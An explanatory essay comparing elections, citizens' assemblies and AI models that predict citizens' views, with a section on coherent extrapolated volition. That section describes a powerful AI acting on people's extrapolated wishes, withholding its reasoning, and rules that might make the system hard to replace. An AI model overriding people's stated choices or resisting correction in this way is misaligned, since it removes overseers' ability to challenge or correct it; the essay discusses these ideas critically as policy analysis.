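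Studies of deliberation need control groups because people's answers can change when they take a survey twice. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two online deliberative polls that the technology company Meta helped to run in 2022 and 2023, the larger with 6,342 people in 32 countries. Opinions in the control groups generally moved closer together without any discussion. Among people who deliberated, opinions moved closer together on some questions and further apart on others.

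They also measured whether people changed places relative to each other. Their measure, Kendall's rank correlation, compares every pair of participants:

*τ* = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion, and 4, 5 and 6 after it. The ratings have moved toward the middle, but all three pairs keep their order, so *τ* is 1. If the same people end at 5, 4 and 6, the final ratings are equally close together, but one pair has switched order, so *τ* is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The people who deliberated had a lower *τ* than the controls on 97 percent of the questions in one poll and 93 percent in the other. This suggests that many of them reconsidered the question rather than simply drifting toward the average.

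Discussion seems to matter more than information alone. According to Fishkin and colleagues, earlier experiments found little or no change of opinion among people who only received information. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk with AI chatbots about either policy proposals or, as a control, travel. The policy conversations moved average opinions in similar directions to the earlier polls but did not narrow the gap between the parties.

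It is less clear how long the changes last. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) says that participants in the Dallas weekend went back to their old views, though they were more likely to take part in civic life. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports on a larger online poll about climate and energy, with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Participants' opinions changed significantly more than the control group's on 22 of the 27 most polarized questions, mostly toward stronger climate policy. A year later, the importance people gave to climate change predicted which party they wanted to control Congress, but only among those who had deliberated.

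In the climate poll, an automated moderator ran the groups, giving each speaker 45 seconds at a time and prompting people who stayed silent. The poll's organizers hope similar software could let the whole public deliberate, which would answer the complaint that a sample leaves almost everyone out. But mass deliberation would again run into citizens' limited time and incentive.

### Trading one field against another

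Landa and Pevnick object to voting issue by issue because all subjects share one budget and affect each other. The same objection applies to Guerrero's twenty single-issue legislatures. The agriculture body might subsidize a fertilizer that the water body wants to ban, and neither would have a reason to give way, even if both had studied their own subject carefully. Guerrero accepts that this is a serious worry. He adds that single-issue bodies can't easily strike bargains across subjects, and that no list will separate subjects neatly.

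He replies that legislatures already divide their work among committees and government agencies, and that good design can deal with the rest. He relies mainly on structural assemblies to coordinate the twenty bodies and keep their policies consistent.

Committees, however, report to a full chamber that can reject their bills. If a structural assembly can only ask the two bodies to talk, the fertilizer dispute may go on indefinitely. If it can overrule them or divide up the budget, it is a general legislature again, and its members need to know something about all twenty subjects. This may be manageable, since dividing a budget takes less detailed knowledge than writing a water law. But unlike elected politicians, members chosen by lottery would have no party colleagues to follow on unfamiliar subjects.

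Greene finds Guerrero's institutions feasible and promising but is not persuaded by his argument for them. She thinks he overlooks how bargaining and competition for power help governments solve problems. She cites John Stuart Mill's view that a deliberating body needs an organized opposition to avoid groupthink, and notes that mass movements for reform would have no obvious way to act through twenty separate panels.

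Boston Review calls the case "not convincing". Its reviewer points out that 54 percent of Americans read at a sixth-grade level and doubts that two years of lessons would equip them to judge experts' testimony on a hard subject. Longer terms would help, but at some point it might be simpler to let the experts decide. The reviewer also expects industries to fill most of the agenda with their own proposals, since few other people would have the time and money to draft them. A citizen who cared about all twenty subjects would then want to join an organization that drafted proposals for every body and monitored them all. Such an organization would in effect be a political party. It could link water policy to farm policy again, but it would probably also revive some of the partisan division that Guerrero blames on elections.

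## The case for modeling what each person would think

Elections bundle policies, and randomly selected assemblies leave out nearly everybody. AI models could in principle avoid both problems by predicting every citizen's view on every question and counting the predictions. The case for this depends on whether the models predict what people think now or what they would think after study.

### Three things a model could predict

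Imagine an electrician called Rosa, who drives her van into the center of a city that is considering charging drivers $10 a day to enter. If a pollster called today, she would oppose the charge, because $10 a day is a lot of money to her.

Suppose Rosa then spends a weekend like the one in Dallas, reading a balanced briefing and talking with people who take the bus. She learns that the charge would probably save her half an hour a day in traffic. She bills customers $40 an hour, so that time is worth $20 a day to her, and she changes her answer to yes. This is her considered opinion, and a model could try to predict it without taking up her weekend.

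A model could also try to predict what Rosa would want if she had far more knowledge and a hundred years to reflect. She might come to care most about children breathing fumes at a school on her route, and want to ban cars from the center. Or she might decide that charging for public streets is wrong because rich drivers hardly notice the fee. Her conclusion could depend on whom she met and which arguments she heard first.

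An AI representative that copied Rosa's present opinion would vote no. AI extrapolation would vote yes if it aimed at her considered opinion, and could vote either way if it aimed at her view after a century of thought. Assuming more reflection should remove more of her mistakes, but it also makes the prediction harder to check. Rosa can confirm her present opinion in a minute. Researchers can test predictions of considered opinions by inviting some of the people they modeled to a real deliberation, but nobody can run that test for a century of thought.

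### A representative for every citizen

In a 2018 TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen an AI representative. He pointed out that in one two-year Congress, the US House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. Citizens could vote on all of them online, but they wouldn't have time to read them. Hidalgo therefore imagined a senate with a software agent for each citizen, which would read every bill and represent that person.

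Online voting without such help has drawn little participation. As Hidalgo explains in *Augmented Democracy*, the Decide Madrid project let residents vote on how to spend €30 million of public money in one round, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes in a city of millions. Chile's Senador Virtual has asked the public simple questions about Senate bills for more than a decade but draws only a few thousand votes per bill.

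In Hidalgo's design, people volunteer data about themselves, such as survey answers and perhaps their reading and shopping habits. They choose a prediction program from an open market and can switch at any time. The program predicts their vote on each bill, and they correct its mistakes. They can let it vote automatically or have it ask them before every vote. Hidalgo wants people to keep their data with a provider of their choice, as they do with email, so that no company holds all of it. He would start with nonbinding votes in places like universities and libraries. When he wrote this, he thought software agents were far too limited for the job, but language models have since removed much of that obstacle.

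The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a similar "proxy" in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). It would vote for its owner, asking first only when the owner's record didn't make the answer clear. Ballots could then hold hundreds of questions with several options each. Most ballot measures today offer only yes or no, and can fail because their wording is slightly wrong. Schneier and Sanders think proxies might appear first outside government, for example to vote the shares that investment funds control. *Habermolt* (2026) reports on a public platform where AI agents already deliberate for people.

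Lavi compares a citizen's AI delegate to a lawyer, who works for the client but knows more than the client. Rosa's delegate might therefore vote for the charge because it would save her money, even though she would say no if asked. But a good lawyer explains the advice and lets the client decide. Lavi worries most that only powerful people could set up her system, and that they would then have to hand their power over to it.

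These schemes are meant to count everyone's views on every question, which neither elections nor lotteries do. Hidalgo noted that only 24 percent of voters took part in New York's latest mayoral election, and that median turnout in European Parliament elections was 42 percent. Schneier and Sanders add that poorer people often vote less. An AI representative would count equally whether the person it represents works nights or runs a campaign. Schneier and Sanders would also have proxies speak for children and future generations, though nobody could correct a proxy for someone not yet born.

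AI representatives voting issue by issue would also end bundling. In Ostrogorski's puzzle, they would choose Green's position on every issue. But the irrigation scheme and the railway from the earlier example would both lose. Hidalgo suggests that a program might eventually write laws to win a certain level of approval. Such a program could find the package that farmers and commuters would both support, but it could just as easily find a wasteful one that lets them exploit the pensioners.

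### What makes a stand-in faithful

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, proposed a formal test for AI representatives. An obvious test would require the model to say exactly what the person would say. They think this is too strict, because many differences in wording don't matter. It is also too lenient, because small errors can grow over several rounds of discussion. They look instead at whether the group's decisions turn out equally good. Slightly simplified, their measure is

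*D* = max | E[*v*(result with the real people)] − E[*v*(result with the models)] |

where *v* is a way of scoring results, E means the average over chance, and the maximum covers every decision procedure and scoring method that the test includes. A perfect set of stand-ins has a *D* of zero.

Researchers tested the idea on data from small groups in the United Kingdom. Three to five people each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. An AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models on the writing of 1,828 participants, then used them to write criticisms on behalf of 462 others. The final statements scored about as well with these simulated criticisms as with the real ones. The scores came from another model that estimates how much each person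 would agree, so the participants never judged the results.

A test based on group decisions can miss mistakes about individuals. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one member's criticism, an AI judge found little difference between good and poor stand-ins, probably because the mediator tends to ignore unusual criticisms. The problem would be much worse in a national vote, where a model that was wrong about Rosa every time would almost never change the result and so would nearly pass. The test is therefore better for judging simulations of a group than claims to speak for one person. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models only for simulation and say they do not advocate them as a replacement for human accountability.

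### From data to a decision

An AI extrapolation system must collect data about people, build a model from it, specify the better conditions, predict each person's view under those conditions, and combine the predictions into a decision. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) carried out most of these steps with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election.

The data came from a website that showed volunteers pairs of proposals from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. They also reported details such as their age, education and political leaning.

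Gudiño-Rosero turned each choice between two proposals into a short text describing the person and the proposal they picked. He added a copy with the proposals in reverse order, because the order can affect a language model's answer. He used the texts from half the participants to fine-tune six language models, all now outdated, and had the models predict the choices of the other half. The models' predictions were usually more accurate than a rule that assumed left-leaning people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's.

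However, the models had only personal details about people in the second group. They would have made the same predictions for two 26-year-old liberal men in Rio de Janeiro with the same degree, even if the two disagreed about everything. A model would need much more information about a person to deserve to be called their representative.

Gudiño-Rosero predicted what people would choose now, so he didn't need to specify better conditions. AI extrapolation would need someone to specify them. For Rosa, that would mean stating which facts she learns, how long she thinks, whom she talks to, and whether she stays as worried about money as she is today. A briefing on traffic would probably make her more favorable to the charge, while one on how the charge affects poor drivers might make her less favorable. Whoever writes the conditions therefore has a lot of influence over the answer.

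The last step also involves a choice. Gudiño-Rosero combined people's choices by win rate, which is the share of comparisons that a proposal wins:

*W* = times people chose the proposal / times it appeared in a pair

Suppose Rosa's city has four options. Ines cycles to work and wants fewer cars in the center. Walter is a pensioner who drives his wife to the hospital there. The table gives invented predictions of how they would rate each option from 0 to 10 after receiving balanced information.

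| Option | Rosa | Ines | Walter | Total | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily charge | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 6/9 |
| Bus lanes | 6 | 7 | 9 | 22 | 7/9 |
| Higher parking fees | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3/9 |
| No change | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2/9 |

If the city holds a majority vote between each pair of options, the daily charge beats every alternative by two to one, because Rosa and Ines both rank it first. If it uses win rates, bus lanes come first. They also have the highest total.

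Each rule has a weakness. Majority voting ignores that Rosa and Ines only slightly prefer the charge, while Walter hates it. Win rates depend on which options are on the list. If the city drops parking fees and no change, which would both lose anyway, the charge wins two comparisons out of three and beats bus lanes. Totals don't depend on the list, but they are only meaningful if Walter's 9 means the same as Ines's 9, and anyone who can make their model exaggerate gains an advantage. The result also depends on what the models predict. If they predicted Rosa's present opinion, which puts the charge last and bus lanes first, bus lanes would win under all three rules.

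The voting rule also affects how much harm wrong predictions do. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) uses AI to fill in the votes of people who abstained, then compares standard majority voting with "fair" methods, which aim to satisfy a wider range of voters. The AI's errors changed the results less under the fair methods. The paper still concludes that human participation is irreplaceable.

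### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the most ambitious proposal of this kind. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI far more powerful than any human should be programmed to act on what people would want under better conditions, but only where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B, so giving Fred box A would not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition". Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity, using four main conditions.

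- People know more. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. With an extra week, someone might find a much simpler way to get what they want.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill his neighbor Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the wish once his hatred faded, it doesn't count.
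- They have grown up further together. The AI has to predict how people would influence each other, instead of imagining each of them alone in a padded cell.

People's wishes about the process matter as well, so the AI would leave out any desire that they would not want it to include.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible. Rosa opposes the charge now, and her support for it is only a short distance away, but her view after a century of thought could be a very long distance from her present one.

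The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and agreement depends on how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people share them. A weak, confused preference among 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. If humanity's distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake. Where it can't predict people's wishes well, it should leave the options open. If it can't work out what humanity wants at all, it should shut down safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky had doubts about his rules for measuring agreement when he published them, because they might make it too hard for humanity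 to replace the system with a better one.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares preventing human extinction with choosing pizza toppings. Almost everyone would want the AI to prevent extinction, but people would still disagree about toppings, so the AI should prevent extinction and not interfere with toppings. By the same reasoning, the AI would probably not decide whether to introduce a congestion charge. CEV is much better suited to choices about humanity's long-run future than to ordinary laws.

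### Why let everyone's wishes decide

Yudkowsky's main reason is that the people who program such an AI, whom he calls "ordinary shmucks", have no special right to decide the future. If they wrote down a few moral principles, the AI might enforce their mistakes forever and ignore every value they forgot to list. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed an AI to value glorious death in battle. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and Yudkowsky expects some of today's customs to look just as bad to later generations.

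He also wanted to give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. He asked how he would advise terrorists who were building one and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to consult what all of humanity would want on reflection, so he thought he should do the same. John (2025) gives a related reason in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*. If everyone has a say, the future doesn't depend on a single moral theory that may turn out to be wrong.

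The programmers would still have a great deal of influence, as Yudkowsky admits, because they would define the starting procedure. They would also have to decide whom to count. Arbital favors counting everyone now alive, because that group is simple to define and includes the people who could object. A commenter there replies that one could argue just as well for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for giving more weight to people with more influence today.

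Yudkowsky accepted that people could also agree on something cruel. If 80 percent of them remained selfish after extrapolation, they might take away the rights of the other 20 percent. He still refused to build in a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten. His safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the system off but not direct it.

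Arbital explains why even this simple check is difficult. A Greek judge might reject a good future because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. But if the Greeks skipped the check, they might miss an error that would destroy the world.

Counting strong wishes heavily creates another danger. Arbital describes a bargaining system in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 99 percent of people would create a heaven, worth 1 to everyone, and 1 percent would create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Failed talks would then be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the majority, slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 percent could demand almost everything in exchange for not risking hell. Thomas Cederborg raised this objection, and Yudkowsky accepted it in 2023. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, potentially including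 himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Yudkowsky never meant CEV as a plan for the near future. The 2004 paper warns readers not to try building it, because the paper describes a goal and not how to reach it safely. Arbital advises against making CEV the goal of the first very advanced AI unless the developers are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. If human-level AI is 20 years away or less, Arbital recommends first building a more limited AI to do a specific task that removes the immediate danger.

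For ordinary politics, Yudkowsky gives a much stricter rule. People shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because they predict badly and like to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes. He thought an extremely powerful AI would need different precautions, but a city government that ran a model of Rosa would be as tempted to interfere as any politician. Under his rule, the model could suggest that she would support the charge if she knew about the time savings. If she heard the argument and still said no, the city would have to count her as opposed.

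### Whether people have views to predict

Many democratic theorists think people don't have fully formed political views until they discuss them with others. Lechterman explains in *The Perfect Politician* that public debate helps people separate their impulses and prejudices from what they believe on reflection. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that this is a problem for their own proposal, because if AI proxies argue among themselves and report the result, citizens miss the discussion that would have shaped their opinions. Citizens may even start to believe the proxy's version of their views.

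Deliberative polls give this objection some support, since discussion seems to matter more than information alone. Rosa might have kept saying no if she had only read the briefing. A model based only on her present opinions and some added facts could easily miss the effect of discussion.

One reply is to model the discussion too. Yudkowsky's fourth condition requires this, although he thought nobody could predict social interaction accurately. He hoped a whole population's views would be easier to predict than one person's, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without knowing how Rosa will vote. But Rosa's AI representative could still be wrong about her views even if the predicted average is accurate.

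The deeper objection is that taking part in politics changes people for the better. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* uses ancient Athens as an example. Its citizens, a small minority of the population, met in an assembly about 40 times a year and took turns on a governing council chosen by lot. A few professional officials could have decided things faster, but citizens would have had less practice in governing themselves. Alexis de Tocqueville, who traveled through America in the 1830s, defended juries for the same reason. He thought they were slower than judges and more likely to make legal mistakes, but taught people to take responsibility. An AI representative could cast the vote Rosa would have cast after a weekend of discussion, but she would miss what the discussion would have taught her.

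Defenders of AI representatives can reply that most people don't get this education now. Cosmos Institute itself says that modern democracy has largely stopped forming citizens in this way. Nobody will study every one of the thousands of bills before Congress, so an AI representative that votes on a minor one takes away very little of this education. Hidalgo hopes that predicted votes would start more debates, since people might argue about a surprising result. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends a more modest role, in which AI helps citizens express and understand each other's views but doesn't speak for them. Cosmos Institute also sees value in software that explains a planning document to the people it will affect. Such tools would make participation easier, but they would still take up some of citizens' limited time.

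The reply is weaker for major decisions. Lechterman describes a view among some philosophers that democracy matters partly because it lets people see their society as their own creation. Even if an AI served their interests perfectly, they might feel like strangers in the world it made. This is a serious drawback when the question is what humanity should value for centuries, and Yudkowsky shared some of the concern. He saw CEV as first aid that would give humanity time to grow up, with direct voting taking over once people were wise enough. He also thought the AI should not argue with people or show its reasoning, because they might then ask it for answers instead of developing their own philosophies. That could help people keep thinking for themselves, but anyone who believed the AI had misjudged them would have no reasoning to challenge.

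## Whose views are represented, and how accurately

Defenders of elections, lotteries and AI models all argue that their method reflects the public's views. They may mean the views people hold now or the views they would hold after study and discussion, and these can differ a great deal. At the Dallas deliberative poll, participants' support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 54 to 39 percent over one weekend.

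### Voters and the people they elect

People who vote are not typical of all citizens. In the 2020 US presidential election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that poorer people also take part less in politics and more often give no opinion when surveys ask about taxes.

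Uneven turnout matters only if nonvoters think differently from voters. Suppose a city has equal numbers of older and younger adults, and 60 percent of the older ones and 36 percent of the younger ones want a new ring road. Only 48 percent of all adults then want the road. But if three-quarters of the older adults and half of the younger ones vote, the road gets 50.4 percent of the votes and goes ahead.

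Election winners differ from the public too. Nearly all members of the US Congress have a college degree, compared with fewer than four in ten American adults, and fewer than three in ten members are women. A legislator can share voters' opinions without sharing their background, and in Mansbridge's selection model, voters look for legislators who share their opinions. But Gilens found that US policy mostly follows the richest Americans when others disagree with them, which suggests that many voters don't get legislators who share their opinions.

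Party programs also don't fully match the views of a party's supporters, and the Brazilian experiment on AI prediction gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. Gudiño-Rosero's party rule predicts that people always prefer the proposal from their own side. When left-leaning participants chose between a proposal in Lula's program and one outside it, the rule was right 71 percent of the time, so they preferred the outside proposal in nearly three of ten choices. The participants were volunteers on a website, so the figure for Brazilian voters in general could be higher or lower.

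### How far a random sample can miss

Suppose that a lottery could draw from the whole population and that everybody it picked agreed to serve. The only remaining error would be chance. If a share *s* of the public holds an opinion, the share among *n* randomly drawn members will fall within this distance of *s* in about 95 draws out of 100:

*m* = 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

This distance is the margin of error. It is largest when the public is evenly split, and halving it takes four times as many members. The table shows the margin for an evenly split public, the risk that a majority of the public becomes a minority of the members (counting a tie as half), and the risk that a small group has no members.

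| Members | Margin of error | Chance that a 55% majority becomes a minority | Chance that a group making up 2% of the public has no member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 13.9 points | 24% | 36% |
| 150 | 8.0 points | 11% | 5% |
| 450 | 4.6 points | 2% | 0.01% |

An assembly of 150, the size of the French climate convention, would therefore side with the minority on a question that splits the public 55–45 about one time in nine. One of Guerrero's 450-member legislatures would do so about one time in sixty. These errors are much rarer when the public leans clearly one way. With 150 members, a 65 percent majority would lose in fewer than one draw in 10,000. Most errors would fall on questions where nearly half the public would have been unhappy whichever answer won.

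### Who accepts the invitation

Real assemblies can't draw members like this, because most people who receive an invitation ignore it. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform left unusually detailed records of its recruitment. In 2003, the Canadian province's election agency drew 200 names from the voters' list in each of 79 districts. Half the people drawn were women, and their mix of ages matched the district's. The organizers wrote to these people, and to more in districts where few replied.

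According to the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the organizers sent letters to 23,034 people and got 1,715 replies. They invited 1,441 of those who replied to local meetings, 1,105 said they would come, and 964 came. According to the Assembly's *How members were selected*, people at each meeting heard what the job involved and declared in public whether they still wanted it. The organizers then drew one man and one woman for each district from a hat containing the names of those who did, who were at most about 4 percent of the people they had written to.

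The people who replied were older than the province as a whole, up to a point.

| Age | Share of replies | Share of adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–24 | 11% | 11% |
| 25–39 | 23% | 26% |
| 40–55 | 35% | 32% |
| 56–70 | 23% | 17% |
| 71 and over | 7% | 14% |

The organizers knew everybody's age, so they corrected for it when they chose whom to invite to the meetings. They didn't control for ethnicity. After the draw, the provincial cabinet approved two more members from the pool, both Aboriginal, apparently to fill a gap the lottery had left.

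### Choosing a fair panel from volunteers

Most organizers now set quotas for several traits at once. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar ranges for age, education and region. Quotas correct the mix but give volunteers very unequal chances of selection. If graduates volunteer in large numbers and other people rarely do, a volunteer without a degree is far more likely to get a seat than one with a degree.

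Some inequality in people's chances of selection is unavoidable, but older selection methods produced much more than necessary. They picked members one at a time and tried to avoid breaking a quota later, but did not control anyone's overall chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called LEXIMIN that chooses among whole panels.

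1. The computer finds a few panels that meet all the quotas.
2. It gives each of these panels a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of serving has as high a chance as possible.
3. It looks for another panel that would raise this lowest chance further, adds it to the list and works out the probabilities again.
4. When no new panel helps, it improves the second-lowest chance in the same way, then the third-lowest, and so on.
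5. A single random draw picks one panel from the list.

An invented example shows the effect. A two-person panel must have one man and one woman, one with a degree and one without. Eleven people volunteer: six women with degrees, three men without, one woman without and one man with. A valid panel pairs one of the six women with one of the three men, which gives 18 possibilities, or pairs the woman without a degree with the man who has one.

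| Volunteers | Chance if all 19 valid panels are equally likely | Chance under LEXIMIN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of 6 women with degrees | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Each of 3 men without degrees | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| The woman without a degree | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| The man with a degree | 5.3% | 14.3% |

The Sortition Foundation, a British organization that runs such lotteries, had an older selection method that gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen in nine of ten real assemblies whose data were tested. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4 percent. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 percent or less, while the newer method, LEXIMIN, gave everyone at least 2.6 percent. By June 2021, the foundation had used LEXIMIN to choose more than 40 panels.

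LEXIMIN needs only a short list of panels to equalize individual chances, so some volunteers may nearly always serve together and others never. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes a method that makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, as in the middle column of the table. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas. Repeated drawing would take far too long, but the paper's program uses a shortcut that worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. The method gives volunteers less equal chances than LEXIMIN does, though a variant can keep LEXIMIN's individual chances and make the choice of panel as random as they allow.

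They also tested how well each method represents traits that nobody set a quota for. They removed one category, such as age, from the quotas and checked whether the panels would have met that category's quota anyway. Panels chosen by the more random methods were more likely to meet it than those chosen by LEXIMIN and similar methods. This matters because organizers can never set a quota for everything that affects opinions.

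### What quotas leave out

An algorithm that selects an assembly can only choose among volunteers. Suppose that half the public follows politics and half doesn't, and that 10 percent of those who follow politics accept an invitation, compared with 2 percent of those who don't. People who follow politics will then make up 83 percent of the volunteers. If 60 percent of people who follow politics support a proposal and 40 percent of everybody else does, the public is evenly split, but 57 percent of the volunteers are in favor. When interest in politics is equally common among men and women, young and old, quotas for sex and age won't close the gap. A larger assembly won't either, because volunteer bias, unlike sampling error, doesn't shrink as the assembly grows.

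People who join citizens' assemblies can differ from the public in ways that quotas may not correct. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that members of Lisbon's assembly, which used no quotas, were more likely than the public to have white-collar jobs and had more formal education, much like elected officials. Quotas could have corrected that. But surveys in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Poland, analyzed by Talukder and Paulis in *Reconsidering Diversity*, found that assembly members were more interested in politics than the public whatever their social background, and that interested people had different views on the topics under discussion. In an Austrian experiment, *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) found that volunteers also differed in locus of control, the degree to which people believe they control what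 happens to them. In simulations of an older selection method, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found that panels met their quotas without giving fair chances to groups that the quotas left out.

The clearest case is the Good Council for Redistribution, which Disslbacher and colleagues studied. In 2024, the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn, who campaigns on wealth inequality, set up an assembly of 50 people to discuss the subject and give away €25 million. The organizers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents, selected members with the LEXIMIN algorithm, paid them €1,200 a weekend, and provided childcare and interpreters. The members closely matched the population in 35 categories.

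Even so, the volunteers were more politically active than the public and more in favor of redistribution. Among volunteers who weren't chosen, average support for taxes on wealth and inheritance was 0.93 on a scale where 1 means supporting both. Taking part in the council had no effect on that score, so the members' strong support for these taxes came from who had volunteered.

The bias is probably worse here than usual, because an invitation to spend an heiress's money on reducing inequality will appeal most to people who dislike inequality. An assembly on sewage or zoning might attract a more typical group. Only 305 of the 1,374 volunteers who weren't chosen agreed to join the study, and those 305 may have been the keenest. Compulsory service, as on juries, would remove much of the bias, but many people would resent it.

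### Predicting what people think now

If every citizen had an AI model of their views, there would be no sampling error, and nobody would have to volunteer for six weekends. People would still have to supply data about themselves, so those with little interest in politics might again be missing or have less accurate models. The main question is how often the models predict people's views correctly.

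In the Brazilian experiment, the best of Gudiño-Rosero's six models correctly predicted 77 percent of choices between two proposals, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The models were more accurate than the party rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule is no help, with 65 to 77 percent accuracy. They were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for people on the left, and for people without a college education, even when he balanced the training data. If the models' predictions were used in a vote, these differences would add a new inequality to the ones that turnout already causes.

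The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Gudiño-Rosero estimated how popular each proposal was from the choices of a random 5 percent of the 267 participants, about 13 people. On a scale where 100 percent is a perfect match with the full group's ranking, the estimate scored about 30 percent. When a model trained on those 13 people also predicted the choices of some of the others, the score rose to about 75 percent. With a 25 percent sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 points, so a pollster with a few hundred real answers needs a model less.

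Accuracy depends heavily on the question. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, created more than 50,000 simulated voters from the records of real ones. In US national elections with two candidates, the models' choices matched those of the people they imitated 84.5 percent of the time. The match fell to 28 percent in a survey about city projects in Aarau, Switzerland, and to 5.7 percent in the actual vote on how to spend part of the city's budget. When the ballot format changed, people's preferences stayed 97 percent consistent, but the models' stayed only 71 to 76 percent consistent.

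The models matched the overall winners in Aarau better than they matched individual votes, especially under the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal share of the budget to spend on projects they support. This seems to reflect the voting rule more than the models. When 80 percent of the real voters were missing and no AI replaced them, 84 percent of the winning projects under equal shares stayed the same.

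Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether models could stand in for people who don't vote. They took 252 people who had voted in Aarau, removed those with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions, and had models vote in their place. This restored more of the original result than replacing randomly chosen voters did. But everybody in the test had voted, so they are a poor guide to people who never vote.

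These models had little data about each person, and more data helps. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a model of each person from the transcript. The models matched their subjects' answers on about 69 percent of questions from a national survey. The subjects matched their own answers only 81 percent of the time two weeks later, so the models were about 85 percent as accurate as the subjects themselves. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing people with their digital twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The twins drew on hundreds of each person's earlier answers, but the correlation between people and their twins averaged only about 0.2. A model can reproduce a person's settled opinions and still poorly predict their response to something new, such as a new bill they must vote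 on.

Newer models have not solved the problem by themselves. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, including two from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, using 640 invented Koreans. Each had a life story, and the group was spread evenly across sex, age, education and region. The invented citizens chose between two positions on each of eight questions from national surveys about the environment and low birth rates, and the researchers compared their answers with those of thousands of real respondents.

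GPT-6-sol, the model studied most closely, missed the public's figure by an average of 31 percentage points, and the other five models missed by 23 to 31. Nearly all of GPT-6-sol's simulated Koreans preferred flexible work to higher parental-leave payments, compared with 61 percent of real respondents. On whether families should get tax breaks or cash, 11 percent of the simulated Koreans chose tax breaks, compared with 56 percent of the public. When two groups of real people differed, such as men and women, GPT-6-sol got the direction of the difference right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51.

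The answers were also too similar to one another. The researchers gave GPT-6-sol's invented Koreans some of the original questions, which had eight or nine options, and asked for their top two. When two invented Koreans had the same sex, age group, education and region, they picked the same two options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two similar real people. The AI agents on Habermolt, the deliberation platform, also tend to hold much the same opinions.

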